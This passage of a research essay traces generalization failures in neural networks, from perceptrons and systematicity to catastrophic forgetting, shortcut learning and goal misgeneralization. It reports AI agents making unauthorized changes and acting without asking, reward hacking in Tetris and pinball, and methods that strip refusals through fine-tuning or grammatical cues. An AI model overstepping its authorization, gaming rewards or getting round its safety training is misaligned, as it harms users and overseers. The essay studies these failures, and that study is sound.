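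The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as reaching the goal. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes had effects visible to outsiders. The rates differed a great deal between models that completed similar numbers of tasks:

| Model | Reached the goal | Made an unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
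| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |

The 12.8% figure includes 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous, such as an order to forward Alice's email when she had sent two with the same subject. The right response was to ask, so any change counted as a violation, and the scoring automatically treated the goal as reached. On the other 156 tasks, only 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorized change. The test also measured whether changes were authorized, not whether they did harm, and an unrequested comment on a ticket may do no damage. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table and may behave better.

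The agents acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous cases, even though they had been instructed to ask instead of guessing. The results don't show whether the agents missed the ambiguity or ignored the instruction, so they can't settle the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky. The results do show that an agent with plenty of common sense can still do more than its user wanted.

The scoring rule returns to an explicit list like Weld and Etzioni's, but this one lists what the agent may change and forbids everything else. Reiter's axioms similarly list the causes of change and exclude all others. The rule is practical because an office system has a limited number of records and a program can log every change to them, whereas a robot in a kitchen has no such log. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), another work on AI agents, still refers to the older research by citing a 2020 paper on avoiding side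 effects.

### An inheritance for misspecification

The researchers who brought the frame problem into alignment used it to explain errors in the stated reward. Amodei and colleagues class side effects under the "wrong objective function", with errors that cause harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". They put changes between training and deployment in a separate category, where the objective is correct but the system learns badly from limited data. Krakovna and colleagues write that side effects can persist after training if the reward is misspecified and doesn't penalize disruptions.

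Inverse reward design, one method they discuss, comes closer to goal misgeneralization. It assumes that the stated reward is right for the training environment but may be wrong about things that never appeared there, so the agent considers other rewards that would have fitted its training equally well. As in goal misgeneralization, the failure it guards against begins when the agent meets something new, but the fault is still in the designer's incomplete reward. The sphere-visiting agent, in contrast, followed the wrong partner even though its reward was still correct in the new situation.

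Krakovna and Rohin Shah, who already knew about the frame problem, later co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, which describes a failure that can occur even when the reward is complete. A better penalty for side effects would not prevent this failure, because an agent has to learn from the penalty just as it learns from the rest of its reward. If every vase in training is blue, an agent penalized for breaking vases might learn to avoid blue objects, and then break a green vase.

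## Systematicity, extrapolation and forgetting in neural networks

An agent that has encountered only blue vases might learn to avoid vases or to avoid blue objects. Which one it learns depends on both its examples and the kind of learner it is. From the 1960s to the 1990s, critics of neural networks mostly blamed failures of generalization on the learner. They argued that networks could not represent some patterns, had no general rules to apply to unfamiliar items, and lost what they had learned when trained on something new.

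### What a perceptron can't represent

A perceptron of the kind Rosenblatt built classifies a picture using intermediate units and an output unit. Each intermediate unit receives input from some of the points in the picture and switches on or off in response. The output unit multiplies each intermediate unit's signal by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts only these weights.

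The simplest pattern that defeats a single layer of weights is "exclusive or", which requires a yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the inputs have weights a and b, and let the threshold be t:

- If neither input is on, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so t must be at least 0.
- If only the first is on, the answer should be yes, so a must exceed t.
- If only the second is on, b must exceed t.
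- If both are on, the answer should be no, so a + b must not exceed t.

The middle two conditions make a + b greater than 2t, and 2t is at least t, so the last condition can't hold. No correct weights exist, so no training procedure can find them. Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its weight is −2 while each input's weight is 1. The four totals are then 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them correctly.

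Minsky and Papert's *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) turned this kind of argument into a theory of which patterns are hard. It defined the order of a pattern as the smallest k for which a perceptron can recognize the pattern using units that each depend on no more than k points. Convexity has order at most 3, because the units only need to check that the midpoint between any two points of a figure is also in it. Parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd, has the highest possible order.

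The proof starts from the fact that parity depends only on how many points are black, not on where they are. One can therefore average the weights over every rearrangement of the points without changing the answers. After averaging, the total is a polynomial in the number of black points, and its degree is at most k, the largest number of points any one unit looks at. To get parity right in a picture of N points, this polynomial must be not above the threshold for 0 black points, above it for 1, not above it for 2, and so on up to N. It therefore has to cross the threshold N times, but a polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times. So k must equal N, and at least one unit has to look at the whole picture. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine used pictures of 400 points, and each intermediate unit could receive connections from only 40.

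It is also hard for a perceptron to tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. The proof is easiest for a perceptron whose units each cover only a small patch. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a small change at either end alone would join the pieces, but changes at both ends would leave two pieces again. For the perceptron to classify these figures correctly, each change alone must raise the total above the threshold. No unit covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes add up, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as connected. This is the same problem as "exclusive or", with the changes at the two ends as the inputs.

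These theorems limit what a machine with one layer of adjustable weights can represent. They aren't about generalization in the usual sense, since a perceptron gets "exclusive or" wrong even on the cases it was trained on. Minsky and Papert also noted that machines with an additional layer can compute parity easily, though connectedness would still take an enormous number of units. They discussed deeper machines in a few lines of their 1969 book, *Perceptrons*, where they gave an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron in this way would be "sterile".

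Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks had failed. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed people from both sides and found that the limits were already well known. A 1961 review had used "exclusive or" to illustrate them, and Rosenblatt had listed the separation of a figure from its background among the "most baffling impediments" to progress. The perceptron's defenders disputed that the limits mattered. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, pointed out that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an even number of dots either. He also thought it virtually impossible to tell by looking which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* was connected.

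Olazaran argues that the theorems alone did not settle the dispute. He says the book came to be seen as a refutation because networks had by then lost their researchers and funding, and he later tied this "official interpretation" to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution. The dates support him. By the mid-1960s, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to adaptive antennas, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had dropped its network for a robot programmed with symbolic methods. But his claim that nothing in the criticism was intrinsically compelling goes too far. Both groups told him that they had tried and failed to train more than one layer of weights, a technical obstacle that rhetoric could not have removed. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, quotes Minsky's boast that the book "put a stop" to papers on perceptrons, but also the computer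 scientist Michael Arbib's view that funding and fashion had already shifted.

Papert gave his account in Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988). He admitted to some hostility, but said that people had read the book as showing that the whole approach was dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". He still doubted the revived networks. One had learned "exclusive or" with back-propagation only after 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle. He warned that nobody had shown that such methods would work at realistic sizes, though they later worked at sizes far beyond any he discussed.

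The perceptron failed Rosenblatt's own test of "pure generalization" because learning to recognize a square on the left did not help it recognize a square on the right. Rosenblatt tried to solve this by adding a layer in which one unit would respond to the same feature wherever it appeared. Convolutional networks, which became standard for images, achieve this by reusing the same weights at every position, so what they learn about a corner in one part of a picture applies to corners everywhere. This was a clear case in which a change of architecture fixed a failure to generalize.

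### The past tense of English verbs

By the late 1980s, the critics had a different complaint, that a network might learn its examples well and still generalize from them in ways no person would. The main test case was a 1986 model by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland that learned to produce the past tense of English verbs.

Pinker and Prince explain how the model worked in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). It broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds. "Strip" became #st, str, tri, rip and ip#, where # marks the edge of the word. Roughly, each group switched on its own input unit, and the input units were connected directly to output units that represented the past tense, also as groups of three sounds. Whenever an output unit was wrong, training adjusted its connections slightly. No part of the model represented the rule "add -ed".

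The model nonetheless behaved somewhat like a child. It got "brought" right at first, then went through a stage of errors like "bringed", and then recovered. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that children need not learn a rule either, and that the rule only describes what they do.

Pinker and Prince reported that after training on 336 regular verbs, about 200 times each, the model was wrong on 24 of 72 new regular verbs. For six of them, including "jump" and "soak", it produced no answer strong enough to count. It gave "squakt" as the past tense of "squat", "typeded" for "type", and "membled" for "mail".

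They traced this to the model's lack of a variable that could stand for any verb stem. A rule that adds -ed to a stem works the same way whatever the stem sounds like. The model instead learned responses to particular groups of sounds, so it responded weakly to a new verb with unfamiliar groups and could respond strangely to one that shared groups with irregular verbs. People don't seem to depend on familiar sounds in this way. *Generalisation of regular and irregular morphological patterns* reported that people were as willing to add the regular ending to an odd invented verb like "ploamph" as to an ordinary-sounding one like "plip". The model was also too permissive, because it could learn rules that no human language has, such as adding -t only to words that begin with b.

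Pinker and Prince attributed many of these failures to the connectionist approach itself, but the model was an early one with no hidden layer. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the task with encoder-decoder networks, which read a word and then produce the answer, both one symbol at a time. They report that this design resolves most of the 1988 criticisms. In later experiments by other researchers, such networks' answers for invented verbs varied with their random starting weights and did not match people's answers especially well. Pinker and Prince had asked whether the model accurately described how children learn, which is still a harder question than whether a network can learn to produce forms such as "mailed".

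### The systematicity argument

In the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made the complaint general. Jerry Fodor's co-author, Zenon Pylyshyn, was a cognitive scientist who also thought of the mind as a system that manipulates symbols. Their argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think certain others. Nobody can understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrase book is different, because he could memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.
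2. The best explanation is that the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, and that each part means much the same in either arrangement.
3. The representations in a connectionist network have no such parts. A network could have a unit for the first thought and none for the second, and nothing in its design would make this unusual.
4. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network, except perhaps in the sense that a network could serve as the hardware for a symbol system.

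One could try to avoid the third step by representing a thought as a set of features, such as John-as-agent, loving and Mary-as-object. Fodor and Pylyshyn show that the network then couldn't tell "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because both have the same set of features. Adding a feature for every combination would require about as many features as there are sentences.

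Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, answered with a method for combining parts without giving each combination its own unit. He represented each word and each role as a list of numbers. He multiplied every number in a word by every number in its role, which gave a grid of products for each pair, and then added the grids position by position. Suppose John is (2, 1), the girl is (1, 3), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of beloved is (1, −1).

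| | Lover | Beloved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 3, −3 | 3, 1, 4, −2 |
| The girl loves John | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2, −2, 1, −1 | 3, −1, 4, 2 |

The two sums differ, although they are made from the same parts. A network can also recover those parts. Averaging the first two numbers of the top sum gives 2 and averaging the last two gives 1, so the result is 2, 1, the list for John. A single set of connections that computes these averages will find the lover in any such sentence, including one about somebody new.

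Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that a network can use this code but doesn't have to, so the code fails to explain why thought is always systematic. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) states the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by building a language of thought out of units, it isn't an alternative to the language-of-thought theory. Systematicity is hard for symbolic theories to guarantee, too. One can write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John", so symbols ensure systematicity only if the rules that use them are general. For AI, the more useful question is whether ordinary training produces networks that combine familiar parts correctly.

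### Copying numbers and following instructions

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a former student of Pinker's, published a simple test in 1998. He trained a network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which always end in 0. It learned to copy even numbers, including ones it hadn't seen. Given the odd number 1111, it tended to answer 1110. People shown a few of the same examples usually infer that the answer repeats the question.

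The reason is how back-propagation changes weights. It changes each connection by the learning rate times the error signal at the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit. The last input unit was 0 in every training example, so its outgoing connections kept their random starting values. The last output unit should have been off in every example, so training adjusted its other incoming connections to keep it off. The output units for the other digits learned to copy, but they did so through changes to their own incoming connections, which the last output unit didn't use. A hidden layer doesn't help, because each output unit still has its own incoming weights.

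The network made no error in its training, because "copy the number" and "copy all but the last digit and then write 0" fit the even numbers equally well. A network that applied the same weights to every digit would have had to learn to copy, just as a convolutional network recognizes a square in a new place. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) recalls that audiences thought he was attacking all neural networks, even though he repeatedly said that his evidence was against a particular kind.

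Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested deep learning networks for systematicity in 2018. They trained networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When they held out commands at random, the networks got more than 99% of them right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, along with many longer commands that used other verbs, and tested them on commands like "jump twice". Accuracy was about 1%. When the correct action sequence was longer than any in training, the best score was about 21%.

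In 2023 Lake and Baroni largely solved the first of these problems by changing how they trained a standard network, without switching to a symbolic design. Each training problem included a few examples of an invented language, and the words changed meaning from one problem to the next. The network therefore couldn't rely on memorized meanings and had to infer each word's meaning from the examples, then combine it with others. It did about as well as people on new problems of this kind, made similar mistakes, and had an error rate below 1% on the "jump" test. It still failed when the correct answer was longer than any it had been trained on.

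Research from 2025 supports the view that much depends on training. Redhardt, Akram and Schug found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that ordinary networks learned to handle new combinations of familiar parts once the networks and their training sets were large enough, provided that the training covered the range of combinations well. When a network succeeded, a simple linear calculation could recover the separate parts from its internal activity. This challenges Fodor and Pylyshyn's third step, though they could reply that the network had become a symbol system. To study step-by-step reasoning, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on chains of letter transformations. The models were nearly perfect on chains like those in training and almost always wrong on new combinations. Because the models were small, these results are limited evidence about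 leading models, which by 2026 could routinely use a newly defined word or a newly written function correctly.

One failure comes close to the kind that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought impossible in people. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on a statement of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of the cases tested but, given the parent, could name the celebrity in only 33%. The models could handle both sentences and could reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the gap was in what they had stored from training.

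Little of this debate carried over into research on goals. Systematicity concerns competence, and nothing in the architecture of Langosco and colleagues' agent prevented it from learning to seek the coin. Marcus's network seems closer to that agent, because it too learned a rule that fitted every training case and failed on a new one. By the standard used here, this is only a resemblance, because Marcus blamed the fact that learning in some weights could not carry over to others, while Langosco and colleagues blame training levels in which the coin was always at the end.

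### New lessons that erase old ones

Papert had noticed another problem with keeping everything in the same weights. In Daedalus he described "exclusive or" as two lessons, saying yes to one-zero and saying yes to zero-one, and observed that either was much easier to learn alone than both together. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found in 1989 that the problem was far worse when a network learned one lesson after another.

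McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on 17 addition problems involving the number 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on 17 problems involving the number 2 and tested it on both sets after each round. The network learned the twos easily, but it got much worse at the ones after a single round, and with more rounds it lost them almost completely. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse at first. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. People also forget when they learn something similar, but in the word-list experiments used for comparison, participants still remembered about half of the first list.

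A network with two weights can show the cause of forgetting. Suppose its output is the sum of its active inputs' weights, which both start at 0.5. The first lesson is that the output should be 1 when both inputs are on, which the network already gets right. The second is that the output should be 0 when only the first input is on. Training on the second lesson alone lowers the first weight to 0, so the output for the first lesson falls to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would satisfy both lessons, and training on a mix of the two would reach them. Training on the second lesson alone does not, because its error doesn't include the error on the first.

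Mixing in old examples is still a common remedy. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed another in 2017, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Forgetting may also be less complete than it looks. Soon after McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg found that a network relearned the lost material much faster than it had first learned it, so some trace of the material had survived.

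### Safety training that wears off

Developers of language models also train them in stages. A model first learns to predict text, then to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Customers may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of harmful compliance, for less than $0.20, made it comply with most harmful requests. Even fine-tuning on a standard set of harmless instructions weakened the refusals. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from about 5% to about 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for Meta's Llama 2.

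Qi and colleagues name catastrophic forgetting as a possible cause and cite Kirkpatrick and colleagues' paper, so the borrowing is documented, though it came through later research rather than directly from the 1989 work. The diagnosis fits only some of their results. Ten examples of harmful compliance teach the model the opposite of its safety training, so even a learner with a perfect memory might change its behavior. The harmless instructions are a closer parallel to the addition problems, because nothing in them contradicts the safety training. Even for those instructions, Qi and colleagues offer a second explanation, that training a model to be as helpful as possible conflicts with its training to refuse.

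In a 2024 follow-up, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changed the first few words of a model's answers, which may explain why the refusals were easy to lose. A model without such training seemed almost as safe if the researchers started its answer with a phrase like "I cannot". Fine-tuning changed those first words the most, and limiting those changes preserved more of the refusals. Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe much of the forgetting in language models as "spurious". After a model seemed to have lost a set of facts, retraining it on half of them brought back most of the other half, so the model had evidently kept the knowledge but stopped using it. This agrees with what Hetherington and Seidenberg had found in much smaller networks.

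How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld and colleagues taught models new tasks by imitation of examples or by reinforcement learning. For the same improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning erased less of the models' earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved a model's answers on the new task from its original answers. Fine-tuning a model on examples written in an unfamiliar style may therefore do more damage than rewarding the better of its own answers.

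A model that has lost its refusals through fine-tuning resembles an agent with the wrong goal, since it remains capable and does what its developers tried to prevent. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas the sphere-visiting agent followed the wrong partner with its weights unchanged. A developer can therefore detect eroded refusals by repeating the original safety tests after each round of fine-tuning, but an agent that learned the wrong goal during training will pass any test that resembles that training. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior much more broadly, which forgetting alone doesn't explain.

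## The tank story and learned shortcuts

Critics such as Pinker and Fodor blamed the failures of neural networks on their design, but in the best-known story about a network that failed to generalize, the fault lay in its training photographs. In the story, the US Army wanted a network that could find camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it correctly classified another 100 that they had held back. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

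Yudkowsky (2008) used this version in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* to introduce an argument about AI safety. He warned readers that the story might not be true, and it probably isn't.

### From a question to a legend

The essayist Gwern Branwen collected more than twenty versions of the tank story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the photographs are taken from satellites, aircraft or the ground. Instead of tanks, the network learns to detect clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network. Writers who cite a source cite another retelling, and these citations go back only to the early 1990s. In the earliest printed version Branwen found, *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus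 and Dreyfus (1992) called the story a "legend" and cited no source. Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, noticed that Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in a 1992 book but left out the word "legend".

A real project resembles the story. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall of Philco-Ford designed a system to recognize tanks in aerial photographs, and published a paper on it in 1964. The system had layers of threshold units, much like a perceptron, but they set the weights by statistical estimation instead of step-by-step training. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. It probably couldn't have relied on the weather, because it reduced each photograph to a black-and-white image using an operation that, according to a 1962 report by Kanal's group, removes the overall level of brightness.

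In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that he was the source of the tank story. At a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, he had heard a talk about a network that could learn to detect tanks in a picture, and had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks the talk was about Kanal and Randall's project, and that as people repeated Fredkin's remark, they began to describe the possible flaw as something that had actually happened. The Army's secrecy would have kept the researchers from correcting them.

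Each step of this reconstruction is plausible, but Fredkin didn't name the speaker and was recalling a remark from fifty years earlier. No one can prove that such a failure never happened, especially since the final reports were secret. The case that the story is a legend rests on contradictions between its versions and on the lack of confirmation. Fredkin never mentioned that anyone had confirmed his suspicion, and Kaufman points out that many people would have worked on such a project, yet none has come forward to say what happened.

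The evidence for how the story spread is uneven. No text connects Fredkin's remark to the version the Dreyfus brothers printed, so apart from his own testimony, the only evidence for a link is that the two share the same reasoning. Yudkowsky wrote that he had seen the story in several places, but he probably didn't take his version directly from the Dreyfuses. His version has 200 photographs, a disappointed Pentagon and tanks under cloudy skies, as does one that Neil Fraser put online in 1998. The Dreyfus version doesn't say how many photographs there were, doesn't mention the Pentagon and has the tanks in sunshine.

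### A different definition of "type"

The Dreyfus brothers told the story to illustrate an argument that would hold even if the story were false. They had already argued in the late 1980s that a network's unexpected answer may show that it was "acting on a different definition" of the relevant type all along.

They describe the same event in two ways. Either the network failed to generalize from its training pictures to the new ones, or it generalized successfully using a rule about shadows that nobody had intended. They evidently prefer the second description, since they call the tank case "creative but unintelligent generalization". But an observer must know what the designers wanted to choose between the two, and the network's weights don't contain that information.

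Much of this applies to Langosco and colleagues' coin agent. Testing either the agent or the tank network on more examples from the same source would have given false reassurance.

The tank network nevertheless lacks most of what makes goal misgeneralization a safety problem. It labels a picture and then stops, so it isn't an agent. By Shah and colleagues' lenient standard, one could say its goal is to sort pictures by weather, because it does that well. This adds little to saying that it learned the wrong rule, since the network never has to overcome an obstacle or choose between plans to sort the pictures.

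The tank network's error also doesn't become more dangerous as its skill increases. Even if it classified the weather perfectly, it would still detect tanks no better than chance. The sphere-visiting agent's skill, by contrast, made its failure worse. An army that relied on the tank network could suffer badly, but because the detector was useless, not because it acted skillfully against the army's interests.

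### Clever Hans and the horse classifier

A much better documented case involves a horse named Hans. In 1904 crowds in Berlin watched him answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to calculate. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes fitting the horse with large blinders and varying whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 6% of 35 when he couldn't.

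Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people unconsciously leaned forward a little, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads slightly upward, and he stopped. The movements were so small that spectators who didn't know about them missed them even when watching closely.

A test can expose reliance on a cue only if it removes the cue. An earlier test of Hans gave a misleading result because its blinders were too small. He could sometimes peer around them, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials with a hidden questioner, which raises the score for such trials from 24% to about 53% and makes it look as if Hans didn't need to see anyone.

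Hans was closer to goal misgeneralization than the tank network was. He was an agent, he learned from food rewards, and he pursued the cue. When the blinders hid the questioner, Hans strained to see him, and he tore at the lines when people tried to tie him. But his aim was presumably still the food. He had learned an unintended way of getting it, and no one showed that he had come to value the head movements for themselves.

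Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar case in a program that recognized horses. It was one of twenty classifiers, each for a different kind of object, trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. To see what it relied on, they worked backward from its output score, dividing the score among the picture's pixels. For many horse pictures, most of the score came from the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom, usually on the left, and the classifier was using the tag to identify horses.

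When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from one such photograph, the classifier no longer recognized a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. The boat classifier, which used the same method, relied on water, and the system labeled a shipwreck on dry land as an airplane.

The standard test did not reveal this. It used average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right pictures above the others, with a maximum of 100. The horse classifier scored 80.45, and a deep neural network that did not use the tag scored 81.60. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without discovering the problem.

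The machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich admitted to an error even closer to the tank story, in a comment that Branwen reproduces. His student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, so the classifier learned to identify the classes by the bubbles and ignored the insects. Dietterich called this "the oldest mistake in the book", even if the tank story was apocryphal.

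### Rules that pass the usual test

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped such cases under the name "shortcuts", meaning rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Their example was a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than appearance.

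Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network might learn according to which tests they pass. The table applies their scheme to five possible rules for telling stars from moons. The moons were smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels also works until the sizes change.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same arrangement | Shapes moved | Shapes resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
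| Memorize each training picture | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Go by location | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Count the white pixels | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Go by shape | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The first rule isn't a solution, memorizing is an extreme case of overfitting, location and pixel count are shortcuts, and shape is the intended rule. Moving the shapes exposes only the location rule, and resizing them exposes only the pixel-count rule, so a network that passes one test may still depend on the other shortcut. The scheme also separates versions of the tank story that people usually treat as the same. In most versions, the network passes a test on held-back photographs, which makes the weather a shortcut. In a few, it fails that test, which would suggest overfitting.

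Geirhos and colleagues describe such errors as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction", which makes the same point as the second of the Dreyfus brothers' two descriptions. Geirhos and colleagues cite Branwen's page for the tank legend, and that page quotes the Dreyfus passage at length. The citation documents that they borrowed the legend, but they could have done so without taking the argument. For the argument, the evidence shows only that the two groups reasoned alike and that Branwen's page could plausibly have passed it from one to the other.

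Alignment research also had some influence on the research on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues cite Amodei and colleagues on reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, and treat it as another form of shortcut. One of their examples is a program that paused a game of Tetris so that it would never lose. Lapuschkin and colleagues likewise discuss the horse classifier alongside an agent that racked up points at video pinball by nudging the table, without using the flippers.

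This makes "shortcut" a broader term than "goal misgeneralization." The pinball agent did what raised its score in the game it had trained on, so its behavior is a case of misspecification. The labels on the stars and moons, by contrast, were correct, and the network's rule failed only when the pictures changed.

Some shortcuts arise even when data is collected carefully. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that people introduce when they gather examples, such as the copyright tags, from correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Randomizing the order of the photographs would have fixed Dietterich's problem. But even a representative sample of waterbirds would show most of them near water, and a network could still learn to rely on the background. Networks often learn a shortcut instead of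 the intended rule because the shortcut is simpler, and they may also do so because it predicts the right label with less noise.

### Whether a network has to resemble us

The Dreyfus brothers concluded from the tank story that a network can share our sense of appropriate generalization only if it shares "size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization" with the human brain. In his book, Hubert Dreyfus made the more modest claim that the network must share our commonsense understanding of the world.

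Dreyfus and Dreyfus had a second reason for the stronger claim. Networks that differ only in details such as their starting weights can agree on every training case and still disagree completely about new ones. Human experts tend to agree even though their experiences differ. The brothers suggested that experts in a field agree because they began with similar lessons in its rules and concepts, which left similar traces in their brains. They thought a network should also acquire concepts before learning from many cases, but admitted that nobody knew how to arrange this.

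The tank story doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Photographs of tanks in all kinds of weather would have removed the shortcut without making the network any more like a brain. The deep network in Lapuschkin and colleagues' comparison is a more direct counterexample, because it ignored the copyright tags without having a brain's size or a human upbringing. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to its earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection that includes related categories such as zebras. Broad training followed by a narrower task is roughly what the Dreyfuses had recommended, so the example also supports their proposal. The deep network still used some shortcuts, such as recognizing airplanes partly by the plain blue strips that the software added to make their pictures square.

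The Dreyfuses were right that architecture matters, but a single suitable feature can be enough to block a particular shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, could not have used the location of the stars and moons. Having a human brain does not prevent shortcuts either. Geirhos and colleagues compare their networks to a student who memorizes a history book, does well on a multiple-choice exam and would fail an essay question. That student has the size, architecture and socialization on the Dreyfuses' list. The Dreyfuses' conclusion is defensible insofar as it says that something besides the training examples has to favor the intended rule. Varied earlier training or a well-chosen design can sometimes do this.

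### Shortcuts in language models

In the years around 2017, Branwen expected shortcuts to become less important as networks grew. He reasoned that a trick such as measuring brightness might separate two categories but is unlikely to work for a thousand, so training on many varied tasks should favor more general rules. He also cited a 2011 comparison in which a program's accuracy at recognizing cars fell from 57% to 36% when researchers tested it on a different collection of pictures. Despite this serious drop, the program had still learned something that carried over. Geirhos and colleagues, however, argued that even very large collections contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

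Results from early language models gave some support to Geirhos and colleagues. BERT, which Google released in 2018, seemed to do well on a test of whether it could follow an argument. But it was relying on words such as "not", and its accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed those cues.

Later models use subtler cues. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Chantal Shaib, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues studied how models associate a question's grammatical pattern with its subject. A model that has seen many questions like "Where is Paris located?" may learn that this pattern calls for the name of a country. It may then answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning. The association can also weaken safety training. When the researchers added text in a pattern typical of harmless reasoning exercises to 1,000 harmful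 requests, one small model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, refused only 2.5% of them, down from 40%.

They found signs of the same association in larger models, including GPT-4o. These models are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the result doesn't show how much the newest models rely on grammar. But it is evidence against the view that broad training removes shortcuts altogether. Branwen was right that broad training produces rules that work across many subjects, but a model can have those rules and still respond to an irrelevant cue.

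### From misread photographs to a wrong goal

Yudkowsky used the tank story to show how a learned shortcut could seem to work while an AI is weak and fail once it is powerful, a danger missing from the Dreyfus version. He was responding to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted a very powerful AI to learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to treat happiness as its goal. If its training pictures all showed smiling people, a rule that accepts any picture of a smile would fit them as well as a rule about happiness. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could satisfy the same rule by filling the galaxy with tiny images of smiling faces.

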